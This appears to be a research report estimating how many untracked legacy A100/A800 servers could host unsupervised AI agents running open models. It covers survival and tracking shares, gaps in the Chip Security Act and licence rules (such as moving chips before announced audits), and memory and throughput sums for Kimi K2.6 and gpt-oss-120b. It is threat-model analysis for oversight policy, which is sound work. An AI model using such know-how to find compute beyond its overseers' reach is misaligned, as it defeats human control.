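The low case assumes an average price of $15,000 for the first period and sums the 5th percentiles for the second. The high case accepts the full capacity series and uses its mid-2024 peak of 8.9 × 10²⁰ operations per second, because the later figure of 2.6 million leaves out chips that Epoch AI believed had gone out of service. Its total of 2.9 million is a cautious upper bound for estimating what an untracked fleet could do, but the price evidence makes that total unlikely.

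The high estimate of chips shipped is about twice the low estimate. The range for tokens per worker-equivalent is much wider, spanning a factor of ten on METR's tasks alone.

### V100s and older chips

The capacity series is the only source for the Volta-generation V100. It peaks at 1.1 × 10²⁰ operations per second in 2021, or about 0.9 million cards at 125 trillion each, and falls to 0.65 million cards by mid-2023. Both card counts are probably too high. If the 30% rule applied to the V100 as it did to the A100, its price would have fallen to about a third of the launch level after three years, while NVIDIA was still selling it.

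The decline in V100s is also hard to interpret. Epoch AI's method removes failed chips on the assumption that a GPU lasts five years on average, yet the Volta line stays flat from mid-2023 to the end of 2024. The line for Pascal, the generation before Volta, stays flat from 2018, which is inconsistent with a five-year lifespan. The decline may therefore come mostly from known data centres replacing their machines, and some of the replaced cards could still work.

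The estimate counts V100s separately, using a working figure of 0.65 million. Each V100 counts as 0.4 of an A100 at 16-bit speed, so together they equal about 260,000 A100s, or 14% of the central total. Memory limits V100s more than speed does, since eight of the 32 GB cards hold 256 GB in total. Pascal chips add little, because all those in the capacity series equal about 7,000 A100s.

### Why the count stops at the A100

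A count that stops at the A100 leaves out most of the computing power that NVIDIA sold before any tracking rule took effect. According to the sales series, NVIDIA had sold 4.3 million H100s and H200s by October 2025; Huang's figure is 4 million. The central estimate of 1.8 million A100s and A800s equals about 570,000 H100-equivalents, so adding 4 million H100s would raise the fleet's rated speed about eightfold. China also received about 1.5 million H20s, a cut-down Hopper chip with roughly 15% of the H100's 8-bit speed, and about 116,000 H800s.

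One practical reason to treat Hopper chips separately from older chips is that a government or NVIDIA could ask Hopper owners to install the Fleet Intelligence software, which does not support the A100. But a Hopper chip without the software is just as untracked as an A100. Because this estimate leaves out Hopper chips, it is a lower bound on the untracked hardware that could run agents.

The cut-off also leaves out Chinese chips of similar speed. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei shipped about 600,000 Ascend 910B chips in 2024 and 2025, each usually rated at about 320 trillion 16-bit operations per second, slightly more than an A100. They are not part of the legacy fleet because they are not older NVIDIA chips, and American export rules were never likely to apply to most of them.

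TechInsights estimated that Google shipped 2 million Tensor Processing Units (TPUs) in 2023 (CRN, *Google Was The Third Biggest Data Center Processor Supplier Last Year*, 2024), while the sales series has about 1 million. Google was the only direct buyer of TPUs until 2026 and presumably still owns the ones in Epoch AI's estimates. It uses them itself and rents time on them to cloud customers. A customer could run agents on a rented TPU, but Google would know where the chip was and could cut off access, whereas no one can cut off access to an A100 that NVIDIA sold to an unknown buyer in 2021.

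## How many of those chips still run, are untracked and could be pooled

The next input in the formula, the share of shipped chips that are usable, is the product of several other shares. Public data don't determine any of them, so each has a low, central and high value below, chosen by judgement from the available evidence. The central values multiply to about 10%, which leaves roughly 184,000 of the 1.8 million A100s and A800s shipped, or 23,000 eight-GPU servers.

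### Cards that have failed

Epoch AI puts the typical lifespan of an AI chip at three to six years. A chip's service life can end because it breaks or because its owner no longer wants it, and in the second case it can still run agents for someone else.

In Epoch AI's capacity series, the computing power of Ampere chips in operation falls by 8% during the second half of 2024. Nobody observed those chips leaving service. Most of the fall results from an assumed average lifespan of five years, with a standard deviation of 1.5 years. Epoch AI chose five years as the geometric mean of published estimates ranging from three years to more than nine.

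Under that assumption, and with the shipment dates in the central estimate, about 60% of A100s and A800s would still work at the end of 2026. The share would be under 20% with an average life of three years and nearly 100% with nine. Epoch AI tried both alternatives and found that its total for all NVIDIA chips changed by about a quarter at most, because newer generations make up most of that total. The estimate for a single old generation depends largely on the assumed lifespan.

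Failure records are a firmer basis, and Epoch AI cites two:

- **Titan.** A study of this American supercomputer followed 18,688 GPUs over six years and found an average of 2.9 years between failures per GPU.
- **Llama 3.1.** Meta reported 268 GPU-related failures in 54 days while it trained this model on 16,384 H100s, which works out to about nine years between failures per GPU.

Some of these failures were probably faults that a restart or repair could fix, so both intervals understate how long a card lasts.

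If cards fail permanently at a constant rate, the share still working is e^(−t/T), where t is the time in service and T is the average time to a permanent failure. By the end of 2026, the average A100 or A800 will have been in service for about 4.6 years. If every failure in the Llama run had destroyed a card, T would be nine years and 60% of the chips would still work, which is the low value. The share would be 80% if a little under half of the failures had been permanent (the central value) and 95% if one in ten had been (the high value).

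At Titan's failure rate, only about 20% of the chips would still run, again if every failure were permanent. Titan's GPUs dated from 2012, eight years before the A100, so the Llama record is the closer match. But Meta's H100s were at most about two years old, and cards that have run for five years may fail more often.

### Cards that owners have retired

Owners have reason to retire working cards when newer ones do the same job with less electricity and rack space. Some retired cards are scrapped or stored, and others go to new owners. Epoch AI notes that second-hand chips turn up in new clusters, and that clusters going offline are harder to track than clusters starting up. To estimate the size of the second-hand market, it assumed that the average GPU stays in a data centre for three years before resale. On that schedule, nearly every A100 would have been resold or be close to resale by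 the end of 2026, since the last ones shipped in late 2023.

Working A100s still seem to have users. CoreWeave was renting out eight-GPU A100 servers in May 2026. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) projects that 15,327 AI research papers will mention the A100 in 2026, almost the same as in 2025, compared with 9,823 for the H100 and H200 together. Mentions of the V100 fell by 34%. These figures count papers rather than chips, and papers appear months after the work. But a card that so many researchers still use probably still has resale value, so few owners would have had reason to scrap one.

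The central estimate is that 85% of working cards are in use or could quickly return to use, with a range of 70% to 100%. Combined with the 80% survival rate, this gives an installed base of about 1.2 million A100s and A800s.

### What "untracked" can mean

A government, the manufacturer and outside researchers each see a different part of the fleet.

No government keeps a register of A100s. Export licences could serve as only a partial record, because the United States has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China only since 2022. About three quarters of the A100s and A800s in the central estimate had shipped by the end of September that year, so most of them probably left no licence record. Smugglers also evade licensing. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that they brought more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025, though few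 of those are likely to have been A100s, which NVIDIA had stopped shipping by then.

NVIDIA knows whom it sold to, but the buyer was often a server maker. According to a 2023 article that Epoch AI cites, servers that NVIDIA packaged itself brought in only about 20% of its data-centre revenue. Companies such as Dell and Supermicro assembled or sold most of the rest. They may know who first owned a card, but they may not know who owns it after a resale.

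Outside researchers have the least information about where the chips are. Air Street Press's index lists 41,208 A100s in known clusters, 2.3% of the central estimate of chips shipped. The index draws on public disclosures, company filings and supercomputer rankings, and it leaves out cloud fleets whose owners do not publish a count. It lists 460,904 Hopper GPUs, about 11% of the H100s and H200s that Epoch AI estimates NVIDIA had sold by October 2025. The index therefore misses most chips of both generations, and an A100 missing from it may well be in a supervised cloud.

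Many of those chips probably belong to buyers other than the large cloud providers, which know where each of their cards is and which customer is renting it. NVIDIA said that large cloud providers accounted for 45% of its data-centre revenue in the quarter that ended in July 2024, according to Epoch AI, which took these to include Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet and Oracle. If A100 sales were split the same way, about 55% went to other buyers.

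Some of the other buyers, such as Meta and the national laboratories, could also account for their cards, which would lower the untracked share. Cloud companies raise it when they sell off old servers, because those chips are then no longer tracked. The central estimate is that half of the installed base is untracked, with a low of 25% and a high of 75%.

A card counts as untracked here only if its operator is not a company or institution that could tell a government, on request, where the card is and who is using it. A stricter reader could count every A100 as untracked because no public register exists, which would double the central result.

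### Whether the new rules reach chips already sold

The Chip Security Act is now likely to become law because, as Eastland notes, it is set to be part of the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. But the Commerce Department might not impose the duty until the end of 2027, because the text that the House Rules Committee (2026) published in June gives it up to a year after enactment to do so.

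The bill has also become looser. As first introduced in the US Congress, it allowed 180 days and required every covered chip to have location verification before export. The House committee's version also accepts periodic on-site audits. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that an operator who knows when the auditors are coming can move chips out first. Rehman has no legal training, but the objection rests on the wording of the bill, which does not require audits to be random or unannounced.

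The duty applies only when a chip crosses a border or changes hands abroad, so the Act could cover some A100s at resale but probably not V100s. The bill covers chips in certain export-control categories, chiefly 3A090 and 4A090, according to the bill tracker PolicyRisk. US rules assign chips to these categories largely by total processing performance, the rated speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits. The A100 scores 312 × 16 = 4,992, just above the main threshold of 4,800, while the V100 scores about 2,000.

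Since 19 November 2026, the Commerce Department has required a licence to send covered chips to certain data centres that rent computing power to companies headquartered in China, according to the law firm Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). The rule can also require one when an operator starts using chips already on site to supply significant computing power to such a company, according to Kasanmascheff's *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*.

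The rule has two large gaps in its coverage of unsupervised agents. It applies only above a total processing performance of 12 million, or about 2,400 A100s (300 eight-GPU servers). It also depends on where the customer has its headquarters, so a company from another country that runs agents for itself would not need a licence, however many chips it used.

Other measures leave existing chips alone. In May, the Commerce Department clarified that its licence rules cover the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies, but it did not require data centres to stop using chips they already had, according to Khaleej Times' *US takes step to halt Nvidia AI chip shipments to Chinese firms* (2026). NVIDIA has promised to check customers' sites after delivery, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*, but it delivered its last A100s years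 ago, and its Fleet Intelligence software does not support them.

Knowing a chip's location would not stop anyone from using it either. The Chip Security Act provides no way to disable a diverted processor, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026). Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsored the Act, plans to propose a stricter law next year that would require a licence to operate an advanced processor and require each processor to verify its licence before connecting. NVIDIA's cryptographic check of a GPU's identity does not work on the A100, so it is hard to see how such a law could cover the legacy fleet. These measures therefore give no reason to lower the untracked share for 2026.

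### Why a count of cards overstates a count of servers

Sixteen A100s in sixteen workstations cannot serve a large model the way two eight-GPU servers can. Kimi K2.6 takes up about 500 GB, so at least seven 80 GB cards have to split its weights and exchange intermediate results for every token.

Serving software often splits each layer of the model across all the cards, which then combine their results after every step. Suppose that a model of this size has 60 layers with two such exchanges in each, and that an exchange carries 7,000 numbers of 16 bits for each token. For the 5,000 new input tokens in one call of the worked example, each card would exchange about 8.4 GB. The time this takes depends on the connection:

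| Connection between cards | Speed | Time to exchange 8.4 GB |
|---|---|---|
| SXM link inside one server | 600 GB/s | 0.014 s |
| Server's general-purpose connection (PCIe cards) | 64 GB/s | 0.13 s |
| CoreWeave's network port between servers | 12.5 GB/s | 0.67 s |

At full rated speed, eight A100s need about 0.13 seconds for the arithmetic on those tokens. The exchange takes about a tenth as long as the arithmetic with SXM links, just as long with PCIe cards, and five times as long between servers.

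An operator with slow connections can instead give each card a few consecutive layers of the model. Each card then hands over only about 70 MB for the same 5,000 tokens, which even the network port can carry in 6 milliseconds. But each token has to pass through all the cards in turn, which slows every session. Cards with different owners could in principle work together this way over the internet. With a 20-millisecond delay at each of eight handovers, no session could write more than about six tokens per second, and one owner switching off a card would stop the whole group. PCIe cards and scattered cards are therefore of some use for slow agents, but the count below leaves them out because the worked example assumes SXM links.

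There is no published split between SXM modules and PCIe cards. Epoch AI notes that most NVIDIA AI chips are in servers, because commercial-scale serving requires them, but PCIe cards also go into servers and some SXM boards hold only four GPUs. The central estimate is that 60% of A100s and A800s (range 40% to 80%) are in servers with eight linked GPUs.

The split between 40 GB and 80 GB cards is equally unclear. NVIDIA introduced the 80 GB version in late 2020, a few months after the original, and shipped most of its A100s after that date, but it kept selling the smaller card. The central value for the 80 GB share is 50%, with a range from 30% to 70%. Servers with 40 GB cards don't have enough memory for Kimi K2.6, though they could run a smaller model.

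The server count excludes V100s because they have even less memory. The 650,000 V100s in the working figure are also between five and nine years old.

Complete servers with different owners do not need fast connections to each other, since each runs its own copy of the model and agents on different servers can cooperate by exchanging text. Scattered ownership limits how many servers one operator could control, because that operator would have to buy, rent or break into them, but it doesn't change how many agents all the owners together could run.

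Many of these servers are busy with paid work, but they still belong in the count because an owner who found agents more profitable could switch. The load factor already accounts for the hours a server spends on other work, so subtracting busy servers here would count the same loss twice.

### The factors together

| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100s and A800s shipped | 1.4 million | 1.8 million | 2.9 million |
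| Share that has not failed | 60% | 80% | 95% |
| Share of those not scrapped or in long-term storage | 70% | 85% | 100% |
| Share of those untracked | 25% | 50% | 75% |
| Share of those in servers with eight linked GPUs | 40% | 60% | 80% |
| Share of those with 80 GB | 30% | 50% | 70% |
| **Share usable** | 1.3% | 10% | 40% |
| **Usable chips** | 18,000 | 184,000 | 1.16 million |
| **Usable eight-GPU servers** | 2,200 | 23,000 | 145,000 |

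Multiplying the shares assumes they are independent, which is unlikely to be quite true. For example, large clouds probably bought more than their share of eight-GPU servers. If so, the untracked half of the fleet contains fewer complete servers than the table implies.

The low and high columns are also extremes, since each requires all six inputs to be wrong in the same direction. If the errors are independent, a more likely range is about 8,000 to 51,000 servers. The untracked share adds the most uncertainty below the central estimate, and the number of chips shipped adds the most above it.

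The memory requirement alone halves the central count. If the model were small enough to run on 40 GB cards, the count would be about 46,000 servers, half with 320 GB of GPU memory and half with 640 GB.

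## Choosing an open model and checking that it fits in memory

The estimate depends on the choice of model. The figure of 23,000 servers assumes a model too big for 40 GB cards, and a smaller model would double that number. A model's total parameters determine how many cards one copy needs, and its active parameters determine most of the arithmetic for each token. Its capability determines whether its agents are worth counting, since even many copies would achieve little if they couldn't finish their tasks.

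Both example models are mixtures of experts. Kimi K2.6 has 1 trillion parameters in 61 layers and accepts up to 256,000 tokens of context, according to the developer's model card, *Kimi K2.6*, on the model-hosting website Hugging Face. The smaller model, gpt-oss-120b, has 116.8 billion parameters in 36 layers, uses 5.1 billion of them per token and accepts up to 131,072 tokens, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). Excluding attention, it needs about a sixth as much arithmetic per token as Kimi K2.6, which uses 32 billion parameters per token.

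### The memory sum

A server can run a model if its GPU memory covers this total:

Memory needed = weights + (cache per token × tokens of context × sessions) + overhead

A model's weights take up memory equal to the number of parameters times the bytes per parameter, but developers rarely store every parameter in the same format. OpenAI stores the 114.7 billion parameters in gpt-oss-120b's expert layers at 4.25 bits each and the other 2.1 billion at 16 bits. The total is 60.9 + 4.2 ≈ 65 GB, which matches the size of the published file.

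The file that people download for Kimi K2.6 is larger than the 500 GB used so far, at about 594 GB according to Discoverer's *Serving Kimi K2.6 on DGX H200 with vLLM and SLURM*, a guide from a Bulgarian supercomputing centre. The configuration file of Kimi K2.5, which has the same architecture and which Hugging Face hosts, makes it possible to trace the difference. Moonshot compressed only the routed experts, the blocks that the routing step chooses between. It did so in groups of 32 weights, and each group needs its own scaling factor. If that factor takes 16 bits, the parts add up as follows:

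| Part of Kimi K2.6 | Numbers stored | Bits each | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routed experts | 1,015 billion | 4 | 507 GB |
| Scaling factors for the experts | 32 billion | 16 | 63 GB |
| Attention, shared experts, embeddings and the rest | 12 billion | 16 | 24 GB |
| Total | | | about 595 GB |

Kimi K2.6 therefore needs all eight cards, and it leaves about 46 GB of the server's 640 GB free instead of 140 GB. Eight-bit weights would not fit at all. The earlier Kimi K2 Instruct has the same number of parameters at 8 bits, and the smallest setup for it is 16 H800s, according to vLLM's *Kimi K2 Instruct*. (vLLM is a widely used open-source program for serving models.)

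Overhead is the working memory for calculations plus the memory reserved by the drivers and serving software. A card sold as 80 GB holds about 86 GB in the decimal units used here for file sizes, so the eight cards hold about 687 GB. The sums below treat the server as a 640 GB machine, which sets aside 7% for overhead. In vLLM's *Kimi K2.6*, the command for NVIDIA's newer B300 cards sets aside 10%. On eight A100s, that would leave only about 24 GB for the cache, enough for half as many sessions as with 7%.

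Published advice for Kimi K2.6 also suggests that this server is at the limit. vLLM specifies either eight H200s, which have 141 GB each, or about 640 GB of memory in total. SGLang's *Kimi K2.6*, the guide for another serving program, specifies at least 140 GB per card. Hyperstack, which rents out GPUs and so gains from recommending bigger machines, calls eight 80 GB H100s the smallest practical setup for a "smoke test", a brief check that the software runs. Eight 80 GB A100s have the same amount of memory.

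### Cache per token

The size of the KV cache depends on the model's attention design. Kimi K2.6 uses multi-head latent attention (MLA), which compresses each token's keys and values in each layer into one short list of numbers. According to the model's configuration file, that list has 512 + 64 = 576 numbers, so 61 layers store 35,136 numbers per token. This takes about 35 KB at 8 bits per number or 70 KB at 16 bits. The 16-bit figure matches the 70 KB per token that *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025) gives for DeepSeek-V3, the model Kimi's design is based on.

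In gpt-oss-120b, the 64 attention heads of each layer share eight sets of keys and values. Each key or value is 64 numbers long, so a layer stores 2 × 8 × 64 = 1,024 numbers per token. Every second layer attends only to the last 128 tokens, so the cache grows with the context in only 18 of the 36 layers. Those layers store 18,432 numbers per token, which take up 18 KB at 8 bits per number or 37 KB at 16 bits. The cache would be twice as large if the serving software kept the full history for all 36 layers.

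A model with fewer parameters can have a larger cache. Singh (2026), in *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall*, calculates that Llama-3-70B, a conventional model from Meta, stores 328 KB of cache per token at 16 bits, nearly five times as much as Kimi K2.6. Llama's weights take 140 GB at 16 bits, which leaves 500 GB free on the example server. But each session with 25,000 tokens of context would need 8.2 GB, so only about 60 would fit.

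### What an A100 or V100 can store and compute

GPU memory can hold numbers in any format, so both chips can store 4-bit weights and an 8-bit cache, but each chip can calculate quickly only in certain formats. Besides FP16 and INT8, the A100 supports BF16, a 16-bit format that covers a much wider range of values than FP16 with less precision. The V100 has no fast BF16 arithmetic. Both example models keep their uncompressed parts in BF16, so someone running them on V100s would have to convert those parts to FP16 and check that no intermediate result exceeds FP16's maximum of 65,504.

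An A100 has no FP8 units, so it has to expand an FP8 cache to 16 bits on every read. This takes some extra work, but the cache still uses half the memory. *Understanding Bottlenecks for Efficiently Serving LLM Inference With KV Offloading* (2026) reports that an INT8 cache also halves memory use, with minimal loss of accuracy. SGLang describes the accuracy loss from an FP8 cache as small but advises operators to disable FP8 caching if accuracy drops.

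An 8-bit cache may also take some engineering to run on A100s. vLLM's recipe enables it for B300s and SGLang's for AMD cards, but neither guide mentions the A100. It is safer to assume a 16-bit cache for an operator who runs the software unmodified.

### How many sessions fit

A session with 25,000 tokens of context needs about 0.88 GB of cache on Kimi K2.6 at 8 bits and 1.76 GB at 16 bits. For gpt-oss-120b, the figures are 0.46 GB and 0.93 GB. Dividing the free memory by the cache per session gives the ceiling:

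| Server and model | Memory left for cache | Sessions at 25,000 tokens (8-bit / 16-bit cache) | Sessions at 128,000 tokens (8-bit / 16-bit cache) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight 80 GB A100s, Kimi K2.6 as published (594 GB) | 46 GB | 52 / 26 | 10 / 5 |
| Eight 80 GB A100s, Kimi K2.6 compressed to 500 GB | 140 GB | 159 / 79 | 31 / 15 |
| Eight 80 GB A100s, one gpt-oss-120b on each card | 8 × 14.7 GB | 248 / 120 | 48 / 24 |
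| Eight 80 GB A100s, one gpt-oss-120b across all cards | 575 GB | 1,241 / 620 | 243 / 121 |
| Eight 40 GB A100s, one gpt-oss-120b across all cards | 255 GB | 550 / 275 | 107 / 53 |
| Eight 32 GB V100s, one gpt-oss-120b across all cards | 191 GB | 411 / 205 | 80 / 40 |

A 500 GB version of Kimi K2.6 is realistic, since Hugging Face's *Kimi K2.6 GGUF* includes one of 460 GiB (494 GB) that uses about 3.8 bits per parameter. Shrinking the weights by a sixth triples the number of sessions, because nearly all of the memory saved goes to the cache. The file Moonshot published is still the better default because Moonshot tested it.

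The Kimi rows assume that the cache is spread across the eight cards. In the most common setup, which splits every layer over all the cards, each card needs the whole compressed cache because MLA mixes all the heads. The server would then hold eight copies, and the published model would have room for only six sessions at 25,000 tokens and 8 bits. Operators can avoid this by giving each card a few consecutive layers, or by using vLLM's decode context parallelism setting, which divides the cache between cards. vLLM recommends that setting for serving more sessions at once on B300s.

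Eight copies of gpt-oss-120b use 522 GB for weights. One copy spread over the server uses 65 GB and leaves room for about five times as many sessions, but the cards then have to exchange data. *Is GPT-OSS Good?* (2025) tested the model on A100- and H100-class cards and found that memory use peaked at around 80 GB per card even with a 4-bit cache. This is weak evidence that a card is full, because serving software often reserves nearly all the memory at the start whether it needs it or not.

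The V100 row is an upper limit based only on memory. The model fits on eight 32 GB cards, but an operator would still have to solve the FP16 problem. Eight 16 GB V100s would also hold one copy, with about 63 GB left for cache. Kimi K2.6 in its published form doesn't fit on any eight-V100 server. Its smallest version in the Hugging Face collection uses 1.8 bits per parameter and takes 235 GB, which would leave about 21 GB on a server with eight 32 GB cards.

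### Getting more agents into the same memory

Agents that start from the same instructions and tool descriptions can share the cache for that text. If 10,000 of the 25,000 tokens are the same for every agent, the server stores those once and each session adds 15,000 of its own. This raises the ceiling for Kimi K2.6 as published from 52 to 86 sessions at 8 bits. Singh treats this sharing as lossless because it doesn't change the model's output.

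Memory use also depends on how the software allocates the cache. Older systems reserved space for the longest context a session might reach, which wasted 60% to 80% of cache memory in production traces that Singh cites. Current systems allocate the cache in small blocks, often of 16 tokens, and waste less than 4%. The table assumes no waste, so it is only slightly optimistic for current software.

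Moving idle caches into the server's ordinary memory allows many more open sessions. vLLM's option for this sets aside 220 GiB per card by default, or about 1,890 GB for eight cards, which would just fit in the 2,048 GB of CoreWeave's A100 server. That would hold about 2,150 idle Kimi K2.6 sessions with an 8-bit cache, or half as many at 16 bits. vLLM tested the option on four B300s with 1,199 GiB in total. Each A100 can exchange data with ordinary memory at about 32 GB/s in each direction, so a 0.88 GB cache would return to the card in about 0.03 seconds, far less than most tool calls take.

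With this option, GPU memory limits only how many sessions can compute at once, while ordinary memory limits how many can be open. If agents on the example server spent 40% of their working time writing, as in Zhu and colleagues' coding sessions, and the server moved their caches out during every tool call, 52 places on the GPUs could serve about 130 agents.

Operators can also compress the weights further, with more risk to quality. Unsloth, which publishes compressed models, offers Kimi K2.6 at 340 GB. Another version in the Hugging Face collection takes 290 GB at about 2.3 bits per parameter. It would just fit on a server with eight 40 GB A100s, a type the count of 23,000 servers leaves out. But most versions in that collection need a modified copy of llama.cpp, a program best known for running models on personal computers. Unsloth's plans for 1-bit and 3-bit versions depended on how far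 their predictions drifted from the original model's. Such heavy compression could make the agents much less reliable over a long task, so the estimate still excludes the 40 GB servers for Kimi K2.6.

### What a smaller model gives up

In May 2026, Kimi K2.6 was the most capable open model on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one number. Epoch AI gave it a score of 152, 8 points behind OpenAI's GPT-5.5 from April. By the end of July, Moonshot had released Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters and uses 104 billion per token, according to its model card, Hugging Face's *Kimi K3*.

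Scores on two tests allow a rough comparison with gpt-oss-120b. GPQA Diamond consists of graduate-level science questions with four possible answers, so guessing would score 25%. Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) is a harder set of questions written by experts in many fields. The developers reported these scores for their own models, which did not use tools.

| Model | Total and active parameters | Size of weights | Fits on eight 80 GB A100s? | GPQA Diamond | HLE |
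|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 117 billion, 5.1 billion | 65 GB | Yes, on one card | 80.1% | 14.9% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 1 trillion, 32 billion | 594 GB | Barely | 90.5% | 34.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion, 104 billion | about 1,500 GB | No | 93.5% | 43.5% |

Kimi K3's size is calculated from its parameter count at 4.25 bits per parameter, the rate for the format Moonshot used. One copy would need three A100 servers, which would have to exchange data over the slow network between them. The simplest setup in vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026) is eight B300s. The obstacle is the weights, as the cache may well be smaller than Kimi K2.6's. Only 24 of Kimi K3's 93 layers use MLA, and the others keep a fixed amount of data per session however long the context gets, as *KV-LTM* (2026) explains. At Kimi K2.6's level of compression, the largest model that would fit on the example server has about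 1.1 trillion parameters, and it would leave no room for sessions.

Moving from Kimi K2.6 to gpt-oss-120b raises the share of wrong answers on GPQA Diamond from 9.5% to 19.9% and more than halves the HLE score. Exam questions only indirectly measure how well a model works as an agent. A long task gives a weaker model more chances to make mistakes, so the gap in completed tasks could be wider than the gap in exam results. For example, an agent that gets each step right 99% of the time completes 50 steps without an error in about 61% of attempts, compared with about 36% for an agent that is right 98% of the time. Real agents can notice and recover from some of their mistakes, which narrows the difference.

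Kimi K2.6 also makes mistakes of this kind. SGLang sent it 2,000 requests designed to test tool use, and it responded to 970 of them with a tool call. About one in ten of those calls (101) broke the format that the tool required.

Capability can also improve while the memory requirement stays the same. Kimi K2.6 has the same architecture as Kimi K2.5 but scored 50.0 on Toolathlon, a test of multi-step work with software tools, compared with 27.8 for Kimi K2.5. Moonshot has since released Kimi K2.7 Code, which has the same architecture and needs about 640 GB, according to vLLM's *Kimi K2.7 Code*. An operator whose A100 server can run Kimi K2.6 could switch to Kimi K2.7 Code without buying hardware.

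## Calculating tokens per second from one eight-GPU server

Eight A100s running Kimi K2.6 for 80 sessions should generate about 600 tokens per second, or 52 million a day. That estimate comes from putting the A100's specifications into Epoch AI's model of inference (running a trained model). Epoch AI built the inference model for racks of 72 GB200 chips, so several inputs are different for the A100.

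### Time for prefill and decode

For each stage, Epoch AI counts only the slower of the two jobs:

Time for a stage = the longer of (operations ÷ rated speed) and (data moved ÷ memory bandwidth)

The calculation uses the longer of the two times instead of their sum because one is usually so much longer that adding the other would hardly change the result. When they are close, the chip can do both jobs at once, for example by loading the next layer's weights while it computes the current layer. *Inference Economics of Language Models* (Erdil, 2025) used the same rule in an earlier model.

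The arithmetic for each token consists of work on the weights and work on attention:

Weight operations per token = 2 × active parameters

Attention operations per token = 2 × (length of a key + length of a value) × tokens of context × attention heads × layers

Kimi K2.6 has 64 attention heads, and its keys and values are each 128 numbers long. With 8,000 tokens of context, each input token needs about 16 billion operations for attention, on top of the 64 billion for the weights. Epoch AI divides the weight operations by the chip's 4-bit speed and the attention operations by its 8-bit speed. By this method, a GB200 rack needs about 1 millisecond of arithmetic to prefill 8,000 tokens for one session.

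Moving the data for that prefill takes far less time than the arithmetic. At the rack's 576 TB/s, reading the 500 GB of weights once takes 0.9 ms and writing the 280 MB of KV cache for each session takes 0.0005 ms, so arithmetic limits prefill speed at any batch size.

For decode, the formula multiplies the reading by the number of output tokens:

Decode reading time = output tokens × (weights + cache per session × sessions) ÷ memory bandwidth

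For 1,000 output tokens, that is 868 ms plus about 0.5 ms per session. The arithmetic takes only about 0.3 ms per session, although each token needs more attention work than in prefill. The server computes attention directly on Kimi K2.6's compressed keys and values, because expanding them at every step would be wasteful. This takes three to four times as many operations but requires reading much less cache.

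### Overlapping the two stages

Chunked prefill is a common way to use the arithmetic units that decode leaves idle. It splits a long input into pieces and adds one to each decode step. *Taming Throughput-Latency Tradeoff in LLM Inference with Sarathi-Serve* (2024) explains that prefilling a long input all at once would make every other session wait for its next token. The loss of speed from splitting can be small, since prefill in one of the paper's tests was close to full throughput at about 512 tokens.

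With the stages overlapped, the time to serve a batch is the longer of total arithmetic and total data movement. For the GB200 rack and requests of 8,000 input and 1,000 output tokens, Epoch AI gets:

Time for a batch = the longer of (1.5 ms × sessions) and (869 ms + 0.5 ms × sessions)

Tokens per second = sessions × 1,000 ÷ time for the batch

The two times are equal at 869 sessions, the threshold given earlier. The 1.5 ms includes 0.5 ms for decode arithmetic, but the same article calculates 0.3 ms a few paragraphs earlier. With 0.3 ms, throughput would level off at about 1,090 sessions instead.

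The overlap works well only for the weights. Sessions have caches of different sizes, so the server can't simply add one session's attention to another's, and it has to run attention separately. Epoch AI therefore used a more detailed version for its published results:

Time for a batch = the longer of (weight arithmetic) and (weight reading), over both stages, + attention time for prefill + attention time for decode

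The difference is small at 8,000 tokens of context but matters more at 25,000, so the A100 calculation below uses the detailed version.

Measurements show the same trade-off between total output and speed per session. In SemiAnalysis's InferenceX benchmarks, GB200 racks serving the Kimi K2.5 family produced 8,980 tokens per second per chip when each user received 64 tokens per second. Throughput per chip fell to 1,545 at 103 tokens per second per user and to 733 at 141, so slightly more than doubling each user's speed cut total output by more than 90%.

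### Fitting the model to measured servers

The formulas leave out communication between chips, imperfect software and the delays in starting each step. To account for them, Epoch AI added three adjustable numbers and fitted them to 111 InferenceX runs of Kimi K2.5 on NVIDIA GPUs:

| Adjustment | Fitted value | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Compute efficiency | 65% | Shortfall from the rated arithmetic speed |
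| Bandwidth efficiency | 30% | Shortfall from the rated memory bandwidth, plus time spent sending data between GPUs |
| Fixed delay | 5 ms per step | Communication delays, scheduling and uneven routing to experts |

The fit minimised the typical error in two measurements, the wait for the first token and the time per token after that. Epoch AI used medians so that a few badly configured runs would not distort the result.

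Before the fit, the model overestimated the throughput of the measured Kimi runs by a factor of five on average. The error was smaller for runs with high throughput, and fitting lowered the estimate for a full GB200 rack only from about 640,000 to 400,000 tokens per second. The full-rack estimate is an extrapolation, because even the largest of those runs used much less hardware than a full rack.

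Each adjustment has the same value for every chip and setup, although some chips have better-tuned software than others. Epoch AI also made the calibration to predict the output of Blackwell racks, not A100s. Software developers have had little reason to tune new models for the A100, which launched in 2020.

InferenceX long relied on single requests of fixed length, which SemiAnalysis now calls an inaccurate way to measure real work. Efficiencies fitted to such requests may be too high or too low for agents, which reuse most of their context.

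A separate measurement suggests 30% bandwidth efficiency is plausible. In *Why Speculative Decoding Works Better Than Predicted on Sparse MoE Models*, Ranjan, Teru and colleagues (2026) profiled an H100 running Qwen3-30B, a small mixture of experts, for one session at a time. The expert code reached 45–49% of rated memory bandwidth, and the attention code 22–25%. Experts make up about 96% of Kimi K2.6's weights, so its efficiency could be nearer the higher figure. But that test ran on few GPUs, while the fitted 30% also has to cover data exchange across a large system.

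### The same calculation for eight A100s

The calculation for the A100 server uses its memory bandwidth of 16.3 TB/s and, for both kinds of arithmetic, its 16-bit speed of 2,500 trillion operations per second. Moonshot's file pairs 4-bit weights with 16-bit intermediate values, according to wafer-ai's *Kimi K2.6 NVFP4*. That page is for a version converted to a newer NVIDIA 4-bit format, which doesn't work on Hopper or older chips.

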